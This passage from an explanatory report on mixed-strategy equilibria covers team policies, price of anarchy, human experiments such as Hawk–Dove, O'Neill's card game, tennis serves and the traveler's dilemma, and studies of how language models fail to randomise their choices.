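To see why, suppose one member could help by switching to some action. Now suppose every member shifts a small probability ε to that action. The chance that this changes exactly one member's action is roughly proportional to ε, and those cases help on average. The chance that it changes two or more members' actions is roughly proportional to ε², so for small enough ε, any harm from those cases can't outweigh the gain. So the policy was not locally optimal.

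The result holds approximately if the payoffs differ slightly. If each payoff shifts by at most ε, no member can gain more than 2ε by changing its policy while the others keep theirs. The proof requires that a policy can move a small probability onto any single action. Some policies with continuous actions, such as those that sample from a normal distribution, cannot do this.

Training does not reach every mixed equilibrium. If two robots must choose the same task, and it doesn't matter which task, choosing by coin toss is still an equilibrium, but it is the worst policy they could share. Training would move away from it, just as a population leaves the mixed equilibrium of a coordination game.

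Sometimes the best shared policy involves no mixing. In one example, ten robots earn 1 if all choose a, and slightly more than 1 if exactly one chooses b and the other nine choose c. Any other combination earns nothing. If each robot chose b with probability 1/10 and c otherwise, they would get the right split only 39% of the time, so always choosing a is the better shared policy.

Their second main result covers changes by several members at once. Except in games where mixing doesn't affect the payoff, a locally optimal shared policy remains locally optimal when members can adopt separate policies if and only if it is deterministic. If it mixes, some team members can always do better by moving in different directions, as the two robots did.

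Emmons and colleagues tested how often this happens by generating 100 games for each combination of two to five players and two to five actions. Finding the true optimum is NP-hard, so they took the best result from 20 searches, ten with a standard optimiser and ten with the replicator dynamics.

| | Random payoffs | Highest payoffs for all choosing the same action |
|---|---|---|
| Games whose best shared policy mixes | 36% to 60% | 0% |
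| Single replicator run finds the best result, two players and two actions | 93% | 58% |
| Single replicator run finds the best result, five players and five actions | 30% | 24% |

In every setting, the best of ten runs reached the best result in at least 87% of games. Mixing was best in 36% of the sampled games with two players and two actions, where the exact share is one-third. In these games, mixing is best whenever choosing different actions gives a higher payoff than matching on either action. Mixing was never best in the coordination games because of how the researchers built them. How often real tasks require mixing therefore depends on how often they reward agents for doing different things, which we can't learn from randomly drawn payoffs.

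They also measured how much players can lose when a mixture is unstable. They changed each player's payoffs by a tiny amount, in the most harmful way possible, and let all players switch to their best replies at once. The average loss ranged from 56% to 90% of the expected payoff. The two robots would lose their entire payoff if each came to prefer the first task very slightly, because both would switch to it and the second would never get done.

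This is a worst case, in large part because both robots switch at the same time. If one robot switched first, the other's best reply would be the second task, and the team would always succeed. Instability is therefore a danger when many copies update together, but it can help agents that learn gradually and separately to divide the work.

A developer can also relax the symmetry without giving every agent its own policy. In another example from Emmons and colleagues, four robots stand at the corners of a square, each holding food or drink. A group of guests at each corner can reach the robot there and the two next to it. A group is worth 2 if it can get both food and drink, 1 if it can get only drink, and 0 if it can't get drink. If all four robots share a policy, the best one is to hold drink with probability 0.59, which gives an average value of 1.66 per group. If only robots at opposite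 corners share a policy, one pair can hold food and the other drink, which gives every group the full 2.

### What a mixed equilibrium leaves out

If both robots want to fail, each gains from choosing the same task as the other. Tossing coins is still an equilibrium, because when one robot tosses a coin, the other expects the same payoff from either task, and reversing the payoffs keeps them equal. If only one robot wants to fail, they are playing Matching Pennies, where tossing coins is also an equilibrium. An observer who sees both tasks chosen equally often can't tell which of these games the robots are playing.

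Piliouras and colleagues show that this ambiguity grows quickly with the number of players and actions. For generic games with N players and m actions each, where m is at least three, at least 2^(Nm) games with essentially different incentives share the same fully mixed equilibrium. With two players and three actions, there are at least 64. The games differ in how a player responds when another departs from equilibrium. If one robot starts to favour the first task, a partner that wants to succeed moves to the second, while a saboteur moves to the first.

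When the robots toss coins, they also gain nothing from having the same goal, because each could succeed half the time by tossing a coin even if its partner were trying to sabotage the work. Piliouras and colleagues prove a similar result for users who spread over identical machines. In the fully mixed equilibrium, each user does no better on average than it could guarantee against opponents who independently tried to harm it.

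The price of anarchy compares the worst equilibrium with the best achievable outcome. In congestion games, where the cost of a resource depends on how many players use it, the price of anarchy for pure equilibria is at most 5/2 if each cost is a linear function of the number of users, with no negative coefficients. A three-player example due to Christodoulou and Koutsoupias reaches this limit. Each player owns two machines, g and h, and a machine's cost to each user equals its number of users. A player can use either their own g and h, or the next player's g and both other players' h machines.

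If everyone uses their own machines, each player pays 2. If everyone takes the other option, each pays 1 for the g and 2 for each h, or 5 in total. Anyone who switched back alone would share their own g with one player and their own h with two, and would also pay 5. The bad outcome is therefore an equilibrium, but only just. If the other two take the bad option with probabilities r and s, it costs a player

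4 − 2r − 2s

more than using their own machines. The difference is zero only if both others are certain to take the bad option. If each does so 99% of the time, own machines are already cheaper by 0.04, and players who learn will move away from the bad equilibrium.

Piliouras and colleagues prove that, under broad assumptions about how players learn, they would almost never reach the worst-case equilibria in this and another standard example. Changing the costs slightly can make such an equilibrium strict, but play then converges to it only from a very small set of starting points.

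A similar argument applies to mixed equilibria in potential games, such as congestion games and teams with a common payoff, where one function gives every player's gain from changing strategy. The function is linear in each player's own probabilities, so if it curves downwards in one direction it must curve upwards in another. Every mixed equilibrium is therefore a saddle, apart from special cases where the function doesn't curve at all. For instance, the two users who pick machines at random have a price of anarchy of 3/2, but if they learn separately they will drift to different machines and the loss will disappear.

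Piliouras and colleagues conclude that the bounds are more pessimistic than the outcomes natural learning produces. A defender of worst-case analysis can answer that a guarantee is meant to cover unlikely outcomes, and that none of these results makes the bound of 5/2 false. In many games the same bounds also apply to the average cost of no-regret learners, whether or not their strategies converge. Mixing may also persist for reasons outside the learning model, for example because the users are copies of one program or because strangers replace them every day. But the results do undermine using the bound to forecast outcomes, or to choose between two designs whose worst equilibria are unlikely.

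Another weakness of the ratio is that it changes when both machines add the same fixed delay, even though this doesn't affect anyone's choices. In the two-user example, adding a delay of 10 to each machine would lower the ratio of expected to lowest maximum load from 1.5 to 11.5/11, or about 1.05. Piliouras and colleagues use the same sensitivity to raise the ratio. They let straight-line costs have a negative constant term, as long as costs stay positive for any actual number of users, and the price of anarchy then has no upper limit.

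Equilibrium bounds can also understate how badly learners do. Suppose a very large population chooses between two identical roads, and the delay on each grows as the p-th power of its traffic. The only equilibrium splits the traffic evenly, which is also the best outcome. Piliouras and colleagues let the population learn by multiplicative weights, a discrete-time version of the replicator dynamics. If the steps are large enough, most drivers use one road one day and the other the next. In the limit, everybody uses the same road, which then carries twice its equilibrium traffic, and the average delay is 2^p times the optimum, a factor of 2 for p = 1 and 16 for p = 4.

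This doesn't contradict the guarantees for no-regret learners, because regret may not vanish when the steps are large and fixed. Small enough steps would bring the traffic to equilibrium, but how small depends on the total number of drivers and on how steeply delays rise with traffic. A company that routes all the cars could estimate both, but companies running separate navigation apps that each react to yesterday's delays might not know either.

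## What people do in games with mixed equilibria

Learning models predict that a single population playing an anti-coordination game will settle at the mixed equilibrium, but that if there are two separate populations, one will end up fighting and the other yielding. *Separating the Hawks from the Doves* (Oprea, Henwood and Friedman, 2011) tested both predictions on students at the University of California, Santa Cruz, who played a version of Hawk–Dove with these payoffs.

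| | Fight | Yield |
|---|---|---|
| Fight | 0, 0 | 15, 3 |
| Yield | 3, 15 | 9, 9 |

The two-action formula gives a mixed equilibrium in which each player fights with probability 2/3 and earns 5. Each would earn 9 if both always yielded.

Seven of the eight sessions had 12 students and one had ten. Each session ran for 20 two-minute periods. Students could switch actions at any time, and a screen showed them their current payoff and their opponents' actions. In half of the periods, each student earned the average payoff from playing everyone else in the room. In the other half, the computer matched each student only with the members of a second group. The instructions mentioned both arrangements, but nobody told the students which one was in force. Students earned $17 on average.

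The table gives the estimated results at the end of a period, with the predictions in brackets. The Gini coefficient measures inequality and is zero when everyone earns the same.

| | One group | Two groups |
|---|---|---|
| Share fighting | 69% (67%) | 58% (50%) |
| Difference in fighting between the two halves of the room | 23 points (21) | 60 points (100) |
| Earnings as a share of the maximum | 55% (56%) | 77% (100%) |
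| Gini coefficient | 0.04 (0) | 0.28 (0.33) |

With one group, the share of fighters reached the equilibrium value within seconds and stayed near it. With two groups, one half of the room became more aggressive and the other yielded, although the separation was still incomplete after two minutes. The same students played both versions, in either order, so the difference came from the matching rather than their characters.

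Chance helped decide which group did better. The computer gave every student a random action at the start of each period, which sometimes put one group above the 2/3 border and the other below it. When the group above the border had ended the previous period fighting, it ended the new period fighting too in 17 of 19 cases. When the other group started above the border, the previous period's pattern returned in only 9 of 20 cases.

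Few individual students mixed in the equilibrium proportions. Most specialised, some usually fighting and others usually yielding, much as in Nash's "mass action" interpretation. Instant feedback probably mattered too. Oprea and colleagues report that in an earlier experiment by Friedman, with 10 to 16 simultaneous rounds, a single population came within one player of the mixed equilibrium in fewer than a third of cases.

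### Staying unpredictable

In a zero-sum game against a single opponent, a player who specialises in one action will lose to anyone who notices. The equilibrium strategy in such games is also called the minimax strategy, because it limits what the opponent can win. O'Neill (1987), in *Nonmetric test of the minimax theory of two-person zerosum games*, tested it with a card game. Two players each pick an ace, a two, a three or a joker. The first player wins if both pick the joker or if they pick two different cards other than the joker, and the second player wins otherwise. A round can only be won or lost, so the players' attitudes to risk don't affect the equilibrium.

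If the second player picks the joker with probability j and the other cards equally often, the first player's joker wins with probability j and any other card wins with probability 2(1 − j)/3. These probabilities are equal at j = 0.4. The same calculation for the second player also gives 0.4, so both players should pick the joker 40% of the time and each other card 20% of the time.

Walker and Wooders (2001), in *Minimax Play at Wimbledon*, describe the experiment's design and retest its data. Twenty-five fixed pairs played 105 rounds each, and the winner of each round got five cents. On average, players picked the joker 39% of the time, almost exactly as predicted. But individual rates ranged from 16% to 72%. Chance alone would have kept nearly everyone between about 26% and 54%. The player facing the 72% opponent could have won about 72% of the rounds by always picking the joker, if the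 opponent hadn't reacted. This player picked it a third of the time and won 42% of the rounds.

The order of the choices was not random either. Brown and Rosenthal (1990), in *Testing the Minimax Hypothesis*, found strong correlation between successive choices in O'Neill's data, and several players responded to their opponent's past moves. Responding to past moves makes sense only if the opponent's play might have a pattern, so Brown and Rosenthal conclude that the players themselves did not expect minimax play. They found no sign that players came closer to minimax play with experience. Walker and Wooders count 15 of the 50 players whose sequences failed a test for randomness, when two or three would fail by chance, and 13 of those 15 switched too often.

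People may choose the wrong mixture, or choose the right one and fail to carry it out. Shachat (2002) tested this in *Mixed strategy play and the minimax hypothesis* by having players of O'Neill's game specify mixed strategies directly. Their choices still differed from minimax, so trouble producing random sequences can't be the whole explanation.

People show similar habits in rock-paper-scissors. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Zheng, Zhou and Wang, 2025) uses data on 90 people who played a version in which the stake doubles when rock beats scissors. For 36 of them, the next move depended significantly on whether they had just won, lost or tied. People can also exploit such habits in an opponent. One computer program repeated its move after a win and, after a loss, switched to the move that beats its last one. Another repeated its move after a loss and, after a win, switched to the move that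 its last one beats. On average, people finished two wins ahead of the first program and more than six ahead of the second.

Whether these individual departures matter depends on what the designer needs. If strangers meet once and at random, the average frequencies determine the outcomes, and these frequencies can be close to equilibrium. But inspectors who visit one site in five on average, as planned, can still be easy to evade if each follows a habit.

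### Tennis serves and penalty kicks

Students playing for five cents a round may have had too little time or reason to learn. Walker and Wooders therefore examined ten matches that leading tennis professionals played from 1974 to 1997, mostly in the finals of major tournaments. They model each point as a game in which the server aims to the receiver's left or right and the receiver guesses a side. In their numerical example, the server's chances of winning the point are as follows.

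| | Receiver guesses left | Receiver guesses right |
|---|---|---|
| Serve to the left | 58% | 79% |
| Serve to the right | 73% | 49% |

In equilibrium, the receiver guesses left two-thirds of the time, the server serves left 53% of the time, and the server wins 65% of points on either side. In a real match, nobody can observe the receiver's guess or the server's four win percentages, one for each combination of serve and guess. But the indifference condition implies that a server should win equally often on both sides.

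The matches provided 40 separate tests, one for each server on each side of the court, and about 3,000 first serves. Servers won 64% of points when they served left and 65% when they served right. The two rates differed significantly in only one of the 40 tests, whereas chance alone would produce about two such results at that significance level. But even these players switched between left and right too often for their serves to be random.

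Equal win rates are evidence more about the receiver's play than the server's, because the receiver's guesses make the server indifferent. The test could also miss a fairly large error. If receivers guessed left half the time instead of two-thirds in the example, serves to the left would win 68.5% of points and serves to the right 61%. With 40 such samples, the test would miss this error 42% of the time. Walker and Wooders also acknowledge that they selected long matches, which may be long partly because both players were playing as the theory predicts.

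*Nash at Wimbledon* finds more departures from the theory in a much larger sample of half a million serves. If the theory held exactly, 5% of tests would reject equal win rates at the 5% level. The estimated share is 45% for women's first serves and 16% for their second serves. Men's serves fit the theory somewhat better, but even the women's serves fit it far better than the choices in comparable laboratory experiments such as O'Neill's.

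*Professionals play minimax* (Palacios-Huerta, 2003) found that professional footballers taking or facing penalties did equally well with each of their strategies, and that their choices did not depend on their earlier ones. *Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) also cites a 2002 study by Chiappori and others as evidence that penalty takers come closer to equilibrium than laboratory subjects do.

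These results may not extend far beyond sport. Professionals have spent years practising one game against opponents who exploit predictable play, and they see the result of each serve or kick immediately and clearly. A taxpayer decides once a year whether to cheat and rarely learns how often others face an audit. A firm that bids in the same online auction every day gets practice and feedback more like a tennis player's. The sports studies also can't show what happens when a designer changes the payoffs, because nobody changed the reward for a particular serve or kick.

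### The pull of a player's own prize

In *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions*, Goeree and Holt (2001) ran laboratory experiments on three versions of Matching Pennies that differed in only one prize. The row player chooses Top or Bottom, and the column player chooses Left or Right. In the first version, the row player gets 80 cents for Top against Left or Bottom against Right, and 40 cents otherwise. The column player gets 40 cents when the row player gets 80, and 80 cents when the row player gets 40. The other two versions changed the row player's prize for Top against Left to $3.20 or 44 cents.

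The row player's equilibrium mixture depends only on the column player's prizes, which never change, so the row player should choose Top half the time in all three versions. Students at the University of Virginia played each version once, with 25 in each role.

| Row player's prize for Top against Left | Top, equilibrium | Top, observed | Left, equilibrium | Left, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
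| $0.80 | 50% | 48% | 50% | 48% |
| $3.20 | 50% | 96% | 12.5% | 16% |
| $0.44 | 50% | 8% | 91% | 80% |

The own-payoff effect is the tendency to choose an action more often when its prize rises, even where its equilibrium frequency doesn't change. Other experimenters have found that the effect weakens with repetition but doesn't disappear. According to Goeree and Holt, players in a similar game studied by Jack Ochs still chose Top well over half the time after as many as 50 rounds.

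The row players who went for the $3.20 made the better choice. Four of the 25 column players (16%) chose Left, so Top earned an average of 84.8 cents and Bottom 73.6 cents. If only three had chosen Left, Bottom would have been slightly better. The four column players who chose Left made the costlier errors, since they could expect about 42 cents from Left and 78 cents from Right.

Quantal response equilibrium, which Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey proposed in 1995, builds such errors into the theory. Players still anticipate correctly how often others choose each action, but they don't always choose a best reply. They choose better actions more often than worse ones, and costly errors are rarer than cheap ones. In the most common version, the odds of choosing action A over action B are

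exp(λ × (expected payoff of A − expected payoff of B)).

If λ is zero, players choose at random. As λ grows, errors become rarer and play approaches a Nash equilibrium.

Let p be the probability of Top and q the probability of Left in the $3.20 game, with payoffs in cents. The conditions are then

p/(1 − p) = exp(λ(320q − 40))
q/(1 − q) = exp(λ(40 − 80p)).

Suppose p were 1/2, as in the Nash equilibrium. The column player would then be indifferent and, by the second equation, choose Left half the time. Top would earn the row player 120 cents more than Bottom on average, so for any positive λ the row player would choose Top more than half the time. Therefore, p must be above 1/2. The result differs from the Nash equilibrium because there an indifferent player must choose the probabilities that make the other player indifferent, whereas in this model an indifferent player chooses both actions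 equally often.

| λ | Top | Left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.01 | 74% | 45% |
| 0.03 | 85% | 30% |
| 0.1 | 71% | 15% |
| 1 | 52% | 13% |
| Observed | 96% | 16% |

The model predicts the direction of the effect even when λ is unknown, but it can't explain the full size, because no value of λ raises the predicted share of Top choices much above 85%. For games that people play only once, Goeree and Holt use a different kind of model, in which players think through what the other will do and each further step of reasoning adds more noise. The weaker effects in repeated games are easier to reconcile with quantal response. More generally, *Stochastic game theory* (Goeree and Holt, 1999) argues that dropping the assumptions of perfect rationality and perfect foresight greatly improves explanations of first decisions, learning and long-run behaviour.

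The symmetric version of Matching Pennies is a weak test of Nash equilibrium, because players who guess blindly or make many errors also produce a 50/50 split. The averages in Hawk–Dove and O'Neill's game are better evidence. Students fought 69% of the time in Hawk–Dove, compared with the 50% expected from blind guessing, and picked the joker 39% of the time in O'Neill's game, compared with 25%.

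### Volunteers and fines

In the mixed equilibrium of the volunteer's dilemma, adding agents makes each one less likely to act and makes it more likely that nobody does. Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017) tested this in *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma*. People volunteered less often in larger groups, as predicted, but the share of groups with no volunteer fell as groups grew, which is the opposite of the prediction.

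They explain this with quantal response equilibrium. In the alarm example, an agent gains 1 if anybody acts and pays 0.25 to act. If every other agent waits with probability q, acting earns q^(n−1) − 0.25 more than waiting. The odds that an agent acts are therefore

exp(λ(q^(n−1) − 0.25)).

Even an agent who is sure that somebody else will act acts by mistake with odds of exp(−0.25λ). Each agent's probability of acting therefore has a lower limit that doesn't depend on the size of the group, so in a large enough group somebody almost certainly acts. With λ = 10, chosen only for illustration, the chances that nobody acts are as follows.

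| Number of agents | Mixed equilibrium | Quantal response, λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6% | 10% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| 5 | 18% | 12% |
| 10 | 21% | 9% |
| 20 | 23% | 6% |
| 50 | 24% | 1% |

In this example, errors make a pair less reliable but a large group more reliable. The large group's added reliability comes with wasted effort, because several agents often act when one would be enough.

Goeree and colleagues also found that some people volunteered much more often than others, a difference that a model with identical players leaves out. If a few people nearly always volunteer, they would help large groups more than small ones, because a large group is more likely to include one of them.

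Group size had a less clear effect on individuals in *Yes, I'll do it* (2019), an experiment in which groups of three to about 100 people played once. The rate of volunteering did not fall consistently as groups grew, and a higher cost discouraged volunteers only in the smallest groups. In most conditions, people volunteered more often than the mixed equilibrium predicts. A designer can therefore expect large groups to fail less often than the equilibrium suggests, but cannot reliably predict how often individuals will volunteer.

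The own-payoff effect also matters for fines. In equilibrium, harsher punishment should reduce only inspections. In Rauhut and Junker's inspection experiment, it also reduced violations, because potential violators responded to their own penalty.

Quantal response equilibrium gives the same pattern. With Rauhut and Junker's payoffs, an inspector gains a net 5 from catching a violator and loses 5 by inspecting someone who complies. If half the people broke the rule, the inspector would be indifferent and so would inspect half the time. Violating would then earn 5 minus half the fine, which is 2 if the fine is 6 and −7.5 if it is 25. The violation rate must therefore be above 50% with the low fine and below 50% with the high one. At λ = 0.5, again chosen only for illustration, raising the fine lowers violations from 63% to 30% and inspections from 66% to 27%.

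A harsher fine can thus deter violations even when both sides know the game well and neither can commit to a strategy. The effect depends on how precisely people respond to payoffs, which λ measures. If λ is very high, violations stay near 50% and the fine mainly reduces inspections, as in the original argument. A regulator who raises fines should therefore record inspections as well as violations, because a fall in detected violations might only reflect fewer inspections.

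### Rules with a good equilibrium

Mechanism designers try to write rules that leave no unwanted equilibrium, but such rules don't protect them if players reach no equilibrium at all. The other games in *Ten Little Treasures* test assumptions that mechanisms rely on, though they were not designed as mechanisms. Unless noted otherwise, 50 students played each version once, in 25 pairs.

In one game, two players each picked an effort level from 110 to 170 and earned the lower of the two levels, minus a cost for each unit of their own effort. Any level is an equilibrium if both choose it, and the highest is best for both. When effort cost 0.1 per unit, most players chose levels at or near 170. When it cost 0.9, most chose levels near 110, even though each player earns 11 if both choose 110 and 17 if both choose 170. As in the stag hunt, the risk of choosing a higher level than the other player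 led them to a worse equilibrium.

Both kinds of failure occurred in a coordination game in which each player chose High or Low. Matching on High paid each player $1.80, matching on Low paid 90 cents, and a mismatch paid nothing. The column player could also choose a third option, which always paid that player 40 cents. A coin toss between High and Low has a higher expected payoff than the third option whatever the row player does, so no equilibrium uses it. In one version, the row player got nothing if the column player chose the third option, and 80% of pairs matched on High. In another, the row player got $4.00 for choosing Low when the column player chose the third option. Only 32% of pairs matched on High in that version, 16% matched on Low, and the other 52% did not reach an equilibrium.

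Changing the payoffs that follow an action nobody should take thus moved most pairs away from the best outcome. The mechanisms of Maskin and of Chen and colleagues contain many rules for such actions, including integer contests, challenges and lotteries on a menu. In theory, the exact payoffs under these rules do no harm once they satisfy certain inequalities, but in this experiment a large prize attached to an unused option was enough to make play unpredictable.

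A unique equilibrium doesn't solve this problem. In the traveler's dilemma, two players each name a whole number of cents from 180 to 300. Both receive the lower number, and the player who named the higher one also pays the other a penalty, R. Naming 300 is never a best reply, because 299 is better if the other player names 300 and a lower number is better otherwise. Once both players rule out 300, they can rule out 299 for the same reason, and after 120 such steps only 180 remains. Both players naming 180 is the only equilibrium for any R above 1.

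When the penalty R was 180 cents, almost 80% of the students named 180. When R was 5 cents, roughly the same share named 300, the opposite end of the range, and the average was 280. In a related experiment with numbers from 80 to 200 and R = 5, the only equilibrium was 80, but the average moved further from it with repetition, rising from about 180 in the first round to 196 in the fifth. With larger penalties, the average in the last rounds was nearly 80.

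Abreu and Matsushima's mechanisms also rely on players discarding bad messages step by step, and some mechanisms use fines as small as the designer likes. The traveler's dilemma suggests that people may not follow the steps if each one gains them little. If the other player names 300, naming 299 instead gains 4 cents when R is 5 and 179 cents when R is 180. One player's small errors also reduce how much the other loses by making them. When R is 5 and everyone else names about 300, a player who names the equilibrium claim of 180 earns only 185. A designer who can't rule out such errors should therefore prefer large penalties to small ones, even if both lead to the same equilibrium in theory.

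People sometimes carry out threats even when doing so costs them money. In one game, the first player chose a safe or a risky action. The risky action lowered the second player's payoff, and the second player could then pay to punish the first. When punishing cost 40 cents, 88% of the first players took the risk and nobody punished them. When it cost 2 cents, about a third of the first players stayed safe, a third took the risk and went unpunished, and a third took it and were punished. Playing safe for fear of punishment is part of a Nash equilibrium, but that equilibrium relies on a threat a purely self-interested player would not carry out. Taking the risk and being punished is not an equilibrium outcome. Goeree and Holt suggest that anger at the first player may explain the punishments.

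Fairness can have the same effect. In a bargaining game with 60 students, the first player proposed how to divide $5. If the second player refused, the amount shrank and the second player proposed how to divide what was left. A self-interested first player should demand $3.00 if refusal reduces the amount to $2, and $4.50 if it reduces it to 50 cents. The average demand was $2.83 in the first case and $3.38 in the second, where 28 of the 30 demands were below the prediction. Even so, second players in the second case often refused, which left only 50 cents to share.

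In the two-group Hawk–Dove game, the equilibrium gave one side 15 and the other 3, yet play still moved towards it. Fighting rose at the start of each period and then declined. Oprea and colleagues think the students may have been carrying on vendettas, which faded as fighting back kept costing them money. People may therefore come to accept an unequal equilibrium when they face the same costs repeatedly, but refuse a similar division if they meet it only once.

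## Whether language models can play mixed strategies

People in games with mixed equilibria often come close to the predicted frequencies on average, although they favour actions with large prizes and switch too often. To do better, a language model must choose the right probabilities and then act on them, so that over repeated runs it takes each action about as often as intended.

Foster tested these abilities separately in November 2026. He tested the ability to choose probabilities with a version of Matching Pennies in which Row wants a match and Column wants to avoid one. The first payoff in each cell is Row's.

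| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | ku, u | u, 2u |
| Bottom | u, 2u | 2u, u |

Here u is a sum of money ($10, $100 or $1,000, all hypothetical) and k is 2, 4 or 8. If Row chooses Top with probability p, Column earns (2 − p)u from Left and (1 + p)u from Right, which are equal when p = 1/2. If Column chooses Left with probability q, Row earns (1 + (k − 1)q)u from Top and (2 − q)u from Bottom, which are equal when q = 1/k. If k increases, Top pays Row more, but Row should still choose it half the time, while Column should choose Left less often.

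Foster tested six models. Anyone can download Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.8 27B and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning. The other three, Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, are the smaller commercial models in their families, so the results may not hold for their developers' largest models.

The prompts labeled the actions with letters instead of names. Foster used three pairs of letters and varied both which letter stood for which action and the order they were listed in, making 12 versions. Every decision began a new conversation, so a model couldn't see its earlier choices.

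When the models reasoned before answering, all of them responded to their own prize. As Row at k = 8, they chose Top in 95% to 99.7% of replies, much like the students in Goeree and Holt's experiment. As Column, they should have chosen Left 25% of the time at k = 4 and 12.5% at k = 8. Haiku came closest, with 19% and 17%. Gemini never chose Left at either value, and Nemotron chose it 47% of the time at both.

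Foster read 48 replies from Gemma, Qwen and Haiku at k = 4 and k = 8. By his coding, 45 of them worked out the equilibrium probabilities correctly, but all 48 then gave arguments for a single action. One Gemma reply noted that in equilibrium it would be tossing a coin, continued "But since I have to pick one", and chose Top.

Picking one action is not a mistake in itself. If Column plays its equilibrium mix, Row earns the same from Top and Bottom, and the prompt described a single decision against a stranger without asking for a random choice. But the same model makes the same choice for many users, so an opponent can learn to predict it.

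Gemini's reasoning depended on its role. As Row, it usually predicted that Column would choose Left often enough to make Top worthwhile. As Column, it predicted that Row would choose Top for the large prize, so it chose Right. If two copies of Gemini played each other, Row would therefore usually get u and Column 2u. Gemini also sometimes recognised the experiment. At k = 4 with $100 stakes, 42% of its Row replies named Goeree or Holt. Gemini chose Top 64% of the time at k = 4, while the other models chose it at least 97% of the time, but there is no evidence that recognising the experiment was the reason.

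### Shares near one half without mixing

At k = 2, the payoffs give Row no reason to prefer either action, and all six models chose Top in 49% to 50% of replies. This even split came from the order of the options, although it looks like equilibrium play. Gemma chose the first-listed action in all 1,440 of its Row replies, and each of the other models did so at least 96% of the time. Half of the prompts listed Top first, so each model chose Top about half the time. If Foster had used only one version of the prompt, Gemma would have chosen Top either always or never.

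An opponent who knows the order of the options can therefore predict nearly every choice, even though the overall frequencies are perfect. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise concludes that near-equilibrium frequencies do not prove that a model is safe from exploitation.

Without reasoning, other details of the prompt also affected the choice of action. Nemotron chose an action 48 percentage points more often when the action was labeled Z than when it was labeled W.

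Some of the variation was real. As Column at k = 4 and k = 8, Gemma and Haiku gave different answers to the same prompt in roughly the equilibrium proportions. Each reply had a definite reason. When the models chose Right, they usually cited its larger equilibrium probability, and when they chose Left, they had broken the tie by looking at the players' joint earnings. As in Harsanyi's account of mixed strategies, the choices look random to an opponent who can't see the reasons for them.

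Guo, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Randomness*, found similar habits in 20 older models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.5 and DeepSeek-R1. In 100 separate sessions, they asked each model to reason about the equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors and then choose an action. Every model stated that the three actions should be equally likely, but seven chose one action at least 84% of the time, and Qwen 2.5 Max always chose the same one. GPT-4 Turbo came closest to equal frequencies. About 11% of its choices would have had to change to make them equal, compared with an average of about 6% for a perfectly random player over 100 rounds.

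The tendency to repeat the most common words in training data does not seem to fully explain the models' choices. Most of the models favoured rock, although "paper" is more common than "rock" in large collections of text. The choices also remained lopsided when Guo and colleagues replaced the three names with meaningless strings of letters. In that version, o1 preferred the first option, DeepSeek-V3 the middle one, and DeepSeek-R1 the first and last.

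### What a predictable player loses

In Foster's game at k = 8, Column's equilibrium strategy is to choose Left with probability 1/8. Row then earns

1/8 × 8u + 7/8 × u = 1.875u

from Top, and the same from Bottom. If Column knows that Row will choose Top, Column chooses Right, and Row gets only u, which is 47% less. Column's payoff rises from 1.5u to 2u.

If Column is predictable, Row can gain far more than Column loses. For example, if Column always chooses Left, Row can choose Top and earn 8u, more than four times the equilibrium payoff, while Column's payoff falls from 1.5u to u.

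Foster estimated exploitability, which is how much an opponent who knows a player's strategy can gain over the equilibrium payoff. He split the replies to each prompt in half, used one half to pick the opponent's best action, and measured what that action earned against the other half. The opponent gained between 16% (Gemini) and 56% (Nemotron) on average across both roles and all versions of the game. Nemotron did worst largely because, as Column, it usually chose Left when Left came first. For the commercial models, each half contained only five replies, so an opponent needs to see very few of a model's replies to exploit it. Foster did not test whether real opponents would learn to exploit the models.

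Trying to outguess an opponent can do worse than mixing. Zheng and colleagues had six models, including GPT-4o, o1 and DeepSeek-R1, play rock-paper-scissors against the same two simple programs that people had beaten. The models did better than people against the program that repeated its winning moves, finishing 4.5 wins ahead on average. But they finished an average of 6.4 wins behind the program that repeated its losing moves, and DeepSeek-R1 finished 20 behind. A player who chose moves at random with the equilibrium probabilities would have matched either program's payoff on average, without having to understand how it played.

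### Acting on given probabilities

Researchers can test the second ability on its own by telling a model which probabilities to use.

Yang and Zhang (2025), in *Failure to Mix*, asked eight models to answer "1" with a stated probability and "0" otherwise. The models almost always answered "0" when the stated probability was 49%, and almost always answered "1" when it was above 50%. A habit such as preferring "sun" to "moon" determined the answer only when both words were supposed to be equally likely, and even a one-point difference in the stated probabilities overrode it.

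The same thing happened in a practical task from genetics, in which researchers match short fragments of genetic material to genes. Some fragments fit two genes equally well. Yang and Zhang described such a fragment to language models and said that 1,000 other fragments had matched gene A and 1,500 had matched gene B. Five models worked out that they should assign the fragment to A with probability 40%, but they almost always chose B. Over many such fragments, A would receive almost none of the 40% it should get.

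Foster repeated the test with nine stated probabilities, from 1% to 99%. When the two probabilities were unequal, a model that followed them would have chosen the less likely action in 17% of replies overall. With reasoning on, Gemma, Qwen, Haiku and Gemini never chose the less likely action, and Luna and Nemotron chose it about 1% of the time. Reasoning raised Qwen's average error from 9 to 18 percentage points.

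A model that reasons before answering often makes up the result of a random draw. About 82% of Nemotron's replies and 65% of Gemma's described an imaginary draw, using phrases such as "the coin landed on". Most of Nemotron's and Qwen's replies also stated that the model couldn't produce a random outcome.

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, link the problem to the later stages of training, in which developers teach a model to follow instructions. In every model family they could compare, models were worse at sampling after this training than before it, and the gap grew with each stage. Yang and Zhang suspect training on questions with one right answer, which rewards a model for always giving the most likely response. The two explanations are compatible, but neither study shows which part of the training causes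 the problem.

Simple fixes helped little:

- **More randomness in the output.** Developers can raise a model's "temperature", a setting that makes less likely words more common. Yang and Zhang set it to the maximum for Gemini 2.5 Pro with almost no effect. In Foster's game, it pushed choices towards one half whatever the right probability was. Gemma's share of Left at k = 8 rose from 28% to 32%, away from the correct 12.5%.
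- **Several answers at once.** When Yang and Zhang asked for two answers in one reply, with "1" at 49%, the first was nearly always "0" and the second nearly always "1". The average was about right, but anyone who saw the first answer could predict the second.
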